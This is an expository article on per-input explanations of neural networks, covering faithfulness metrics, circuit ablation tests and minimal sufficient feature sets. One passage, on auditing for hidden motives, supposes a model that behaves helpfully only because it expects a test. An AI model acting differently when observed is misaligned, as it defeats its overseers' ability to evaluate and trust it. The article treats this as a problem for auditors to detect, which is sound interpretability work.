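# Short, Faithful Explanations of a Neural Network's Individual Outputs: Do They Exist?

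## What counts as a short, faithful explanation of one output

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a label, a credit score or a guess at the next word. Engineers design a training process that adjusts the numbers until the outputs on example data are good enough, rather than writing the rule that leads from input to output themselves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms this process produces. Anyone who wants to know why a network gave a certain output therefore has to work it out from the network itself.

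A per-input explanation is an account of why a network gave its output on one particular input. It is faithful if it accurately describes what the network does. An explanation can sound convincing or agree with the facts of the world without being faithful. For example, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed contradictory mechanisms, so at least one explanation was wrong.

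### Networks, activations and next tokens

Most networks consist of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the result, so its output is h = σ(Wx + b). The weights W and constants b stay fixed after training. The numbers h, called activations, vary with the input, and the next layer takes them as its input.

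Two toy networks are small enough to explain completely. Each has four input features (parts of the input), and each feature is a single digit, 0 or 1. The threshold network outputs 1 when 2·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 is at least 3, which a single unit with weights 2, 1, 1, 1 can compute. The parity network outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and it needs an extra layer. One way to build it uses four hidden units. The first switches on if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output is the first minus the second plus the third minus the fourth.

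On the input 1111, the threshold network outputs 1, because x1 and x2 already contribute 3 and the other two inputs cannot lower the total. The parity network outputs 0, because the input has an even number of 1s.

A large language model is a much bigger function of the same general kind. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the work of layer ℓ as a sum:

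h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention update) + (feed-forward update)

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score z, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: token i gets exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The model then draws a new token at random from these probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). It writes a long answer by predicting one token at a time (*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, 2024).

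Explaining a language model's output requires first defining "the output". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Paris" is then sampled, the network's computation explains the 60% but not why the random draw picked "Paris". Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore leave the sampling method out of what an explanation of the model should cover. The thing to explain is a probability, a logit, or the difference between the logits of two rival tokens. A 300-token answer has 300 such outputs to explain, and each depends on the tokens before it.

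### One output or the whole model

Sharkey and colleagues trace two strands of research to two questions. Local explanations address why a model made a particular decision, and global explanations address how it solves a general class of problems.

Local explanations can be much shorter than ones that must hold for every input. In the threshold network, fixing x1 and x2 at 1 determines the output for 1111. But a list of features that determines the output for every input has to include all four. For example, when x1 is 1 and x2 and x3 are 0, the output depends on x4, and similar cases exist for each of the other features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a list of features that has to work for every input often contains nearly all of them.

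*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that, for a given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one, if error means the largest mistake in the region each explanation covers. This is because an explanation that fits everywhere also fits near the input. A network that nobody can summarise as a whole may therefore still have short explanations for many of its individual outputs.

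### Two useless answers

The answer "it output y" to the question "why did the network output y?" is short and true, but it only repeats what the question already states.

Another answer is the complete list of the arithmetic. For the threshold network this is a decent explanation, because the list is only a handful of multiplications and additions and a comparison with 3. For a large language model, the list is too long to read. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open language model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. By the rule in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes about 208 billion operations, plus the attention calculations. Someone who read one operation per second would need about 6,600 years. The model card for *Kimi K3* gives a vocabulary of 160,000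 tokens and lists of 7,168 numbers, so the final multiplication, which produces the logits, accounts for more than a billion of those operations. These counts are for a single position in the text, so with a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic behind the first token of the reply is roughly 8,000 times as long.

The same two extremes appear in proofs about a whole model. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, discusses an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others. They trained a small language-model-style network on an algorithmic task, then wrote several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The shortest proof shows only that the network is at least 0% accurate. The longest checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy.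 The proofs in between use some of the network's structure, and these are the ones ARC finds explanatory.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the dispute over what the customer was entitled to know reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Mondaq's legal commentary, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, adds that a detailed step-by-step description of the process fails for the same reason. In the court's view, it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

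### What an explanation has to add

The court's suggestion includes a statement of what would happen if things were different, which both useless answers lack in a usable form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that explanations yield testable predictions. "It output y" predicts nothing that the questioner did not already know, and the list of arithmetic allows predictions only by running the whole network again by hand.

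So an explanation needs to specify the range of changes to the input that it covers. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as a simple model with low error within some distance r of the original input. Rao uses a neighbourhood N(x) of the input x and measures error by the worst mistake in it. If N(x) contains only x, "always output y" is a perfect explanation. Another of Rao's theorems shows that if N(x) contains every possible input and no error is allowed, the explanation can be no simpler than the shortest program that computes the same function as the network.

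Rao also argues that local explanations stay short for moderately large neighbourhoods, with a length that grows only as the logarithm of the radius. This does not hold in general. Suppose a network's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Within a radius of ε/L, the constant answer "about y" is then accurate to within ε, but this is the same useless short answer as before. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao cuts the ball into small cells and gives each cell its own constant, but counts only the length needed to state the radius, the tolerance and L. The explanation must also specify the constants. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of input features, and the length of the explanation grows with it unless the constants follow a pattern. Whether a short explanation exists therefore depends on the particular network and input.

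An explanation also needs a language, meaning a fixed set of possible statements and a rule for measuring their length. It must also be practical to check. Running the threshold network on the four inputs where x1 and x2 are both 1 is enough to confirm that those two values determine its output on 1111. For an image of 784 black-or-white pixels, a claim that 100 of them determine the label covers 2^684 images, or about 10^206. Nobody can run the network on that many images one at a time, so without a more efficient method, the claim could be short and true but impossible for anyone to verify.

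With these pieces in place, the question has an exact form. Take a network f, an input x, a language L (from here on the letter stands for the language), a maximum length k and a tolerance ε:

Is there an explanation E in L with length(E) ≤ k and error(E; f, x) ≤ ε?

The error is the worst-case or average difference between what E implies and what f does over the chosen range of changes. One can also fix k and find the smallest error, or fix ε and find the smallest length. Rao shows that both describe the same trade-off curve. The formula does not include how hard an explanation is to check, which has to be worked out separately for each language.

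Much existing work fits this pattern. For instance, Bassan and colleagues reduce a family of problems to finding the smallest set S of input features whose value v(S) is at least δ. Here v(S) can be the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary at random. The explanation's length is then the number of features in S, and its error is 1 − v(S). The list of all an input's features always has zero error, but it shows only that this input gives this output.

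### The answer depends on the language

Parity shows how much the length of an explanation can depend on the choice of L. If any three of the inputs in 1111 are fixed, flipping the fourth still changes the output, so a list of inputs that determines the output must include all four. With a hundred inputs, the list must include all hundred. But "the number of ones is even" is a complete explanation, and it is six words long for any number of inputs.

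The length of the shortest explanation can differ even between two languages that both consist of lists of inputs. Bassan and colleagues distinguish features that are enough to keep an output from features whose change can flip it, which they call contrastive reasons. For parity on 1111, the shortest list of the first kind has four inputs and the shortest of the second kind has one, since flipping any single input changes the output. For the threshold network, both shortest lists have two inputs, because fixing x1 and x2 keeps the output and changing both flips it.

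The length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in, even when that language is general enough to express any computer program. Rao measures length as the number of bits in the shortest program, and a classical theorem guarantees that switching from one universal programming language to another changes this number by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the function. But the constant can be hundreds or thousands of bits, which is negligible compared with a large network but enormous for an explanation meant to fit in a sentence. The language also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the network, and its words have to be ones the audience already understands. Otherwise, anyone could add a word that means "whatever this network computes", and every explanation would have length one.

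The units of length vary accordingly. Researchers count input features, or interactions, which are effects that a group of features has only jointly. For explanations that trace the computation inside a language model, they count the nodes and edges of a graph. Others count bits or words. There is no standard conversion between these units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that different measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently, and that a plain count of entities treats a very complicated entity and a very simple one alike. Such a count would wrongly rate a five-node graph as short even if each node took a page to describe.

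Explanation languages also differ in whether they can be faithful to a network's internal computation or only to its inputs and outputs. "The number of ones is even" is true of every network that computes parity, including one that compares x1 with x2, compares x3 with x4 and then combines the results, without counting to four. We can distinguish that network from the one with four counting units by describing their activations, but not by describing only their inputs and outputs. Real networks can also compute in unexpected ways. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network, similar in design to a language model, that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, where a person would add and carry.

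The right language and tolerance depend on who is asking. The Austrian customer wanted to understand and contest a decision, so she needs an explanation in plain words about a few items of personal data. An engineer debugging an image classifier may be satisfied with a list of pixels that holds for most similar photographs, if it reveals that the network recognises fish by the fingers of the people holding them, an example mentioned by Sharkey and colleagues. The requirements are strictest in an audit for hidden motives. A model that answers helpfully because it is helpful and one that does so because it expects a test can produce the same text, so an auditor needs an account of the internal computation. The auditor also needs ε to be small, because whatever the explanation leaves out may be the motive.

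## How faithfulness is measured

An auditor who wants a small error ε also has to decide how to measure it. Researchers use several tests, and an explanation can pass one and fail another.

A measure of faithfulness should not depend on how convincing people find the explanation, which is its plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with an imagined system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the text. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Highlighted content words look more sensible, so users trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task, but they learn nothing about how the model reached its answers.

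Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human ratings from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude human-labelled correct answers, since we should be able to explain a network's mistakes as well as its successes. They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because a simplification loses information and the loss will show on some input. They want faithfulness measured by degree, and the degree can differ between tasks and even between inputs.

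### Imitating the network and predicting the world

One way to explain a network is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, scores a linear surrogate g of a network f by

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. A score of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that g does no better than always giving the network's average output.

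Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs. The surrogate imitated the network well, with λ = 0.92, but predicted the real costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. Measured against the real costs on the same kind of scale, the network scored 0.87, the linear model 0.78, and the surrogate 0.67.

In a second experiment, on California house prices, the surrogate imitated the network about equally well in middle-income areas and in the richest tenth (λ was about 0.65 in both). It predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richest tenth. A perfectly faithful surrogate would have made the same errors as the network in both.

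Fidelity measures only whether outputs match. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The two parity networks are a counterexample, because they make the same predictions although one counts to four and the other compares pairs.

### Keeping and removing input features

Another family of tests changes the input. Early versions erased the words that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the decision changed, or erased the lowest-ranked words and checked that it did not. Jacovi and Goldberg credit two groups in 2019, Yu and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues, with turning this into two graded measures. The second group's benchmark is known as ERASER. If S is the set of features in the explanation and p(y) is the probability of the original output y, the measures are

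sufficiency gap = p(y | full input) − p(y | only S kept)

comprehensiveness = p(y | full input) − p(y | S removed)

A good explanation has a small sufficiency gap, because S is enough to reproduce the output, and high comprehensiveness, because S is necessary for that output.

Neither formula specifies what "removed" means, and a network needs some value for every input. To test whether "x1" is a sufficient explanation of the threshold network's output on 1111, we keep x1 = 1 and replace the other three inputs. If we set them to 0, the total is 2, which is below 3, so the output flips and the explanation scores 0. If we draw them at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the total reaches 3 unless all three are 0, so the output stays the same with probability 7/8. A third common replacement is each input's average value, here 0.5, which brings the total to 3.5 and gives "x1" a perfect score.

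Under the necessity test, x1 doesn't matter at all, although it has twice the weight of any other input. If we set x1 to 0, the other three inputs still add up to exactly 3 and the output stays at 1. Erasure works best when features contribute independently, and here the other inputs can make up for the loss of x1.

Another problem with the average is that no real input contains 0.5, and a network's behaviour on such inputs can depend on arbitrary details of how it was built. In the parity network with four counting units, suppose we keep x1 at 1 and set the other inputs to 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The third unit has to switch on at some total between 2 and 3. If it switches on at 2.4, the output flips, and if it switches on at 2.6, the output stays the same. Both versions compute parity correctly on all sixteen real inputs, so the explanation's score depends on a detail that has no effect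 in normal use. Similarly, when a tester covers part of a photograph with a grey square, an image classifier may change its answer because of the square itself rather than what it hides.

One fix is to take the replacement values from real data. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be, as when part of one photograph fills a gap in another. Using only real inputs that share the kept features would avoid this, but for a large image there are usually none. A generative model can fill the gap instead, but the faithfulness score then depends on that model too.

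Another repair is retraining. The tester deletes the features from every training example, trains a new network on the damaged data and measures how much accuracy falls. The new network was trained on data with the blanks, so they no longer distort its predictions. For the threshold task with all sixteen inputs equally likely, the best possible network is right 62.5% of the time without x1 and 87.5% of the time without x2. This ranks x1 first, as its weight would suggest. But the test measures how useful a feature is to a different network across the whole dataset. If two features carry the same information, deleting one doesn't lower the new network's accuracy, even if the original network used only that one.

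### Helping someone predict the output

An explanation can also be tested on people. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim, people see an input and an explanation but not the model, and try to predict its output. An explanation can pass by giving the answer away, so it is safer to ask for predictions on related inputs that the explanation was not written for. The explanation's simulatability is then

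accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A reader who knows only that the threshold network outputs 1 on 1111 might guess 1 for every input, which is right for 8 of the 16. Given the explanation "because x1 is 1", the reader might predict that the output always equals x1, which is right for 14. Given "because x1 and x2 are both 1", the reader might predict 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is right for only 12. The first explanation is therefore better by simulatability. The second is better by sufficiency, because setting x1 and x2 to 1 guarantees an output of 1, while setting x1 alone does not. The rankings differ because sufficiency concerns only the inputs that match the explanation, while simulatability also counts predictions on the others.

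The score also depends on what readers already know and how they generalise. Like fidelity, it says nothing about the inside of the network.

### Testing circuits

For a language model, an explanation may consist of parts of the network instead of parts of the input. One such explanation is a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that, according to its discoverers, produces a certain behaviour. Its nodes are usually feed-forward blocks and attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Its edges carry the output of one node to another.

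A standard test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To test a circuit for this task, researchers first run the model on an altered sentence with different names and record its activations. Then they run it on the original sentence, but replace every activation outside the circuit with the recorded one. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is sufficient.

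Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, score the result by

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that fits the altered sentence. N is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that C gives the same logit difference as N, and 0 means that it gives the same difference as ∅. Scores can also be above 1 or below 0.

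To test necessity, researchers replace the circuit and leave the rest of the network unchanged. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit scores 1 when only the circuit is kept and 0 when only the circuit is removed. A circuit that scores 1 on the first test may not score 0 on the second, because other components may compensate when it is gone (*Slaying the Hydra*, 2026), as the other three inputs did for x1. The first test can also overstate the importance of a set of components. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), some control sets of attention heads did well when everything else was set to zero, but removing them did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit.

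The logit difference compares only two tokens. A stricter test compares the whole distribution p of the full model with the distribution q of the circuit, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is 0 only if the distributions are identical. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 60%, "John" 10% and all other tokens 30%, and the circuit gives them 30%, 5% and 65%. "Mary" is six times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and f(C) = 1. But the divergence is about 0.25, because the circuit halves the probability of the answer we want to explain.

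A circuit also identifies parts of the network without describing what they compute. Researchers test claims about this computation by comparing the network with a proposed algorithm. Suppose the claim is that a language model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and that certain activations store the carry. Mueller and colleagues replace these activations with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the best method reached 65% in its best layer, so the algorithm was at most a partial account of how the model adds.

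### How the choice of ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone testing a circuit by ablation must make. For example, a tester can ablate whole nodes or single edges, at every position in the text or only at some. The seven earlier studies it surveys each used a different combination of choices.

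Miller and colleagues retested a well-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the median score well above 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from individual altered sentences rather than averages over many sentences, and replacing values at every position also lowered them. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

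Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The circuit recovers 85% of the full model's logit difference if we average over the prompts before dividing, but 288% if we divide first and then average. Dividing first also gave much higher scores for the real circuit.

The spread in scores between prompts is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a single output. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and many others were far from the average. A circuit that matches the model on average may fail to explain what the model did on a given prompt.

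Miller and colleagues conclude that the value used to replace activations partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero also destroys the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, so a circuit has to include that mechanism to pass the test. Using averages over similar sentences preserves the mechanism, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. They confirmed this in a tiny model compiled from a known program, where one edge carried only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needed that edge when its values were replaced with zeros, but not when they were replaced with values from another input, which had the same positions, so the program had two correct circuits.

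Zeros are an arbitrary choice and, like random noise, can push a model far outside its normal range. Mueller and colleagues prefer values from a matched altered input, since the component would really take these values. Another method, optimal ablation, trains constant replacement values to do as little damage as possible. In the benchmark, altered inputs led to better circuits than averages or optimal constants, as expected, because the benchmark also used altered inputs for scoring.

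The problem persists in newer work. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit contained 371 of the model's 528 nodes and scored 1.00 in a patching test, but only 0.35 when everything else was set to zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that many studies keep every edge that leaves a selected node, including edges outside the circuit. Keeping those extra edges raised the apparent accuracy of the paper's own circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

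### How the threshold changes the size

The benchmark tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges, its two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1

CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so it is closer to faithfulness. The best CMD is 0, and random circuits had about 0.7. The best method overall, which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients, had a CMD of 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small and 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B. Its CMD was 0.22 on a set of difficult school science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combinations of methods lowered the GPT-2 figure to 0.02 in a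 follow-up competition.

These results show progress over random selection, but they are weak evidence about short explanations because CMD gives equal weight to every percentage of the edges. A method would also score 0.03 if its circuits recovered nothing with less than 3% of the edges and everything with more. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore proposes a summary score that gives small circuits more weight.

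Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, shows how much depends on the required faithfulness. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small in two ways, once normally and once with small hostile changes to the internal representations of words, which makes a model more robust. Both versions solved the Mary-and-John task more than 99% of the time. The same method then searched for circuits in both, among 32,491 edges:

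| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the standard model seems to have the shorter explanation. At 95%, the standard model's circuit is eight times as large as the robust model's and contains about half of all the edges. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust versions and with a second set of training texts. Elimadi doesn't count a circuit below 85% as faithful, which excludes the only row in which the standard model does better.

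The search tried only certain sizes, so tied results may differ slightly. The numbers are also upper limits on the size of the smallest circuit, because the method ranks edges by estimated effect and does not try every combination. Even so, the standard model needs 16 times as many edges at 95% as at 85%, so a claim that an output has a short explanation means little without a value for ε.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

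Even with a fixed test and threshold, more than one explanation may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is parity for two inputs. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in an average of about 536 ways. This gave 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

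Starting from an algorithm did not identify a single explanation. Two different algorithms could be matched to the network's activations in 159 ways with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not identify a single one either.

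Large language models are too big for such a count, but repeated searches give some evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, all for the task of copying a word from earlier in the text. In the largest model, two circuits from the same kind of data shared on average only 38% of their combined edges, but the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's data. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This looks more like one mechanism with interchangeable extra edges than many different mechanisms.

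Some of the variation is noise from the search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), circuits from resampled prompts shared 56% of their edges on average, and changing the settings could reduce the overlap to below 10%. The paper warns that this instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally valid. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this caution, since a different way of scoring edges gave circuits that were similarly faithful and at least as stable, often more stable. It also found that differently worded prompts activate different circuits.

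Per-input explanations avoid part of this problem. For one prompt and one altered version of it, the effect of replacing a component can be computed exactly, without averaging over prompts. But we may still have to choose between several sets of components that all pass. In the threshold network, x1 together with any one of the other inputs guarantees the output on 1111, so there are three equally short, true explanations.

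### Which test supports which claim

The threshold network on 1111 shows how the verdict changes with the claim:

| Claim | Test | "x1" | "x1 and x2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| These features guarantee the output | Try every value of the others | Fails on 1000 | Passes |
| These features usually keep the output | Draw the others at random | 7/8 | 1 |
| The output would change without them | Set them to 0 | No change | Output flips |
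| They help a reader predict other outputs | Predict all 16 outputs | 14 right | 12 right |

Testing a claim about a network's internals requires intervening on them. Keeping a circuit's activations and replacing the rest can show that the circuit is able to produce the output. Only removing the circuit can show that the intact model depends on it, and if the output doesn't change, another part of the network may be acting as a backup. Both results hold for the replacement values used and may not hold for others.

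For an auditor looking for a hidden motive, a high score for one account is weak evidence if nobody has tested the alternatives. The auditor needs to run an intervention for which the rival accounts predict different outputs. In the parity networks, the auditor could look for a unit that responds when x1 and x2 differ, and switch it on during a run on 1111. This will flip the output if the network compares pairs, but a network that counts to four will have no such unit.

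## Input features that guarantee the output

One of the simplest explanations of an output is a list of input features that guarantee it, such as "x1 and x2" for the threshold network on 1111. A tester doesn't have to choose replacement values for x3 and x4, since the claim covers every value they can take.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Let f be a function of n input features and x the input to explain. A set S of features is sufficient if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, call such a set a certificate. The certificate complexity of f at x is the size of the smallest one:

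C(f, x) = min { |S| : f(y) = f(x) for every y that agrees with x on S }

This is the length of the shortest explanation if the language consists of lists of features and we allow no error.

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its members makes it insufficient. On 1111, the threshold network has four minimal sets: {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}. The last set needs all three members because they add up to exactly 3 when x1 is 0. It is minimal but not smallest, since the other sets have only two members. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses "subset-minimal" for minimal sets and "cardinally-minimal" for the smallest ones.

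The gap can be much wider. Suppose a function of 100 inputs outputs 1 if x1 is 1 or if all the other 99 inputs are 1. When every input is 1, {x1} is sufficient on its own. The set of the other 99 is also sufficient, and it is minimal because if we free x1 and any one of the 99, setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. A minimal set can therefore be 99 times as large as the smallest sufficient set.

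The threshold network's three smallest sets are equally good explanations, so a reader who sees only "x1 and x2" might wrongly conclude that x2 matters more than x3.

A contrastive set is a set of features that can flip the output when we change only their values. Such a set is closer to what the CJEU suggested for the credit applicant, although the applicant would also need to know which new values would flip it.

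S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S do not form a contrastive set. So every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, since otherwise we could leave the whole contrastive set free and use it to flip the output. For the threshold network on 1111, the minimal contrastive sets happen to be the same four as the minimal sufficient sets. The weights add up to 5, so we must fix inputs with a total weight of at least 3 to hold the output at 1, and change inputs with a total weight of at least 3 to flip it.

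### How long the shortest set can be

Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, which gives an easy way to prove that no short explanation exists. If we can find k contrastive sets, no two of which share a feature, then every sufficient set must contain a different feature from each of them, so it has at least k features.

For parity, each feature is a contrastive set by itself, so a sufficient set must contain all the features, whatever their values.

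A majority vote over 101 inputs outputs 1 when at least 51 of them are 1. Fixing any 51 of the inputs that are 1 guarantees this output, because the remaining 50 can't form a majority. If only 50 are fixed, the other 51 inputs could all be 0, which would change the output to 0. Fixing inputs that are 0 as well doesn't help, because they count toward the opposite output. When all 101 inputs are 1, any 51 of them will do, so there are about 2 × 10^29 equally short explanations.

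In a majority vote among 101 people, the smallest sufficient set has 51 votes, whether the result was close or unanimous. The smallest contrastive set has one vote if the result was 51 to 50, and 51 votes if it was unanimous. For a 51 to 50 result, saying that one changed vote would have reversed it is much shorter than listing enough votes to guarantee it.

Most functions are nearly as bad as parity. Suppose a function has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and a fair coin decides its output separately for each of the 2^100 possible combinations. Take one of these combinations as the input to explain and choose m features to leave free. The free features can take 2^m combinations of values, including the original one. The other 100 − m features are a sufficient set only if the coin gave the original output for all the other 2^m − 1 combinations, which has a probability of 1 in 2^(2^m − 1). The expected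 number of valid choices is therefore

(number of ways to choose m features from 100) / 2^(2^m − 1)

For m = 4, this is 3,921,225 / 2^15, or about 120. For m = 5, it is 75,287,520 / 2^31, or about 0.035. The probability that at least one valid choice exists can't exceed the expected number, so the chance that we can leave out five features is at most about 3.5%. The shortest explanation therefore almost always lists at least 96 of the 100 features. Larger inputs hardly change how many features we can leave out. With a million features, the expected number of ways to leave out eight is about 4 × 10^−34.

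A trained network need not resemble a random function. There are 2^(2^100) functions of 100 binary inputs, and a network with a million 32-bit weights can compute at most 2^32,000,000 of them, a tiny fraction. Training narrows the choice further. Flipping one input of a random function changes the output half the time, so a network that behaved this way could not reliably give the same label to two photographs of the same fish.

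These arguments only show that short sufficient sets are possible. A small network with 100 counting units can compute the parity of 100 bits, and it has no short sufficient set for any input, so we have to look for such sets in actual networks.

### How a verifier finds a sufficient set

The search is easy for monotone functions, such as the threshold network, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. To test whether some of the ones in 1111 are sufficient, we only have to set the others to 0. If the output is still 1, it will be 1 for any other values of those inputs. Blanc and colleagues describe an algorithm by Angluin that starts with all the ones and tries to remove them one at a time.

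If we begin with x4, the total on 1110 is 4, so we can remove x4. The total on 1100 is 3, so we can remove x3 too. Removing x2 would then lower the total to 2, and removing x1 would lower it to 1, so both stay and the answer is {x1, x2}. If we begin with x1 instead, the total on 0111 is 3, so we can remove x1, but then all the others have to stay and the answer is {x2, x3, x4}. The order in which we try the features determines which minimal set the algorithm finds.

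Most networks are not monotone, and their inputs are often continuous. For these, researchers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the output cannot change anywhere within a region of inputs. The region usually has a radius ε. (This ε is a distance between inputs, not the tolerated error of an explanation.) Each free feature may move up or down by at most ε from its original value, and the features in the explanation may not move at all. The search then works as follows:

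1. Hold every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature, along with all those already freed.
3. Ask the verifier whether any allowed change to the free features alters the label.
4. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free. If it finds a change that does, hold the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
5. Repeat with the next feature until none is left.

One pass through the features is enough, because if letting a feature vary could change the output now, it could still do so when more of the other features can vary too.

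Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + x3) and h2 = max(0, −x1 + x2 − x3)

The network chooses class A if h1 − 4·h2 is at least 0, and class B otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, so the network chooses A. We now let the free inputs take any value from 0 to 4.

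If we free x2, h1 stays at 5. The sum inside h2 lies between −4 and 0, so h2 stays at 0 and the class cannot change. We leave x2 free and try freeing x1 as well. Now h1 is at least 3 and h2 is at most 1, so the score could be as low as −1, and it is when x1 = 0 and x2 = 4. We hold x1 again. If we free x3 instead, x2 = 4 and x3 = 0 give a score of −10, so we hold x3 too. The result is {x1, x3}.

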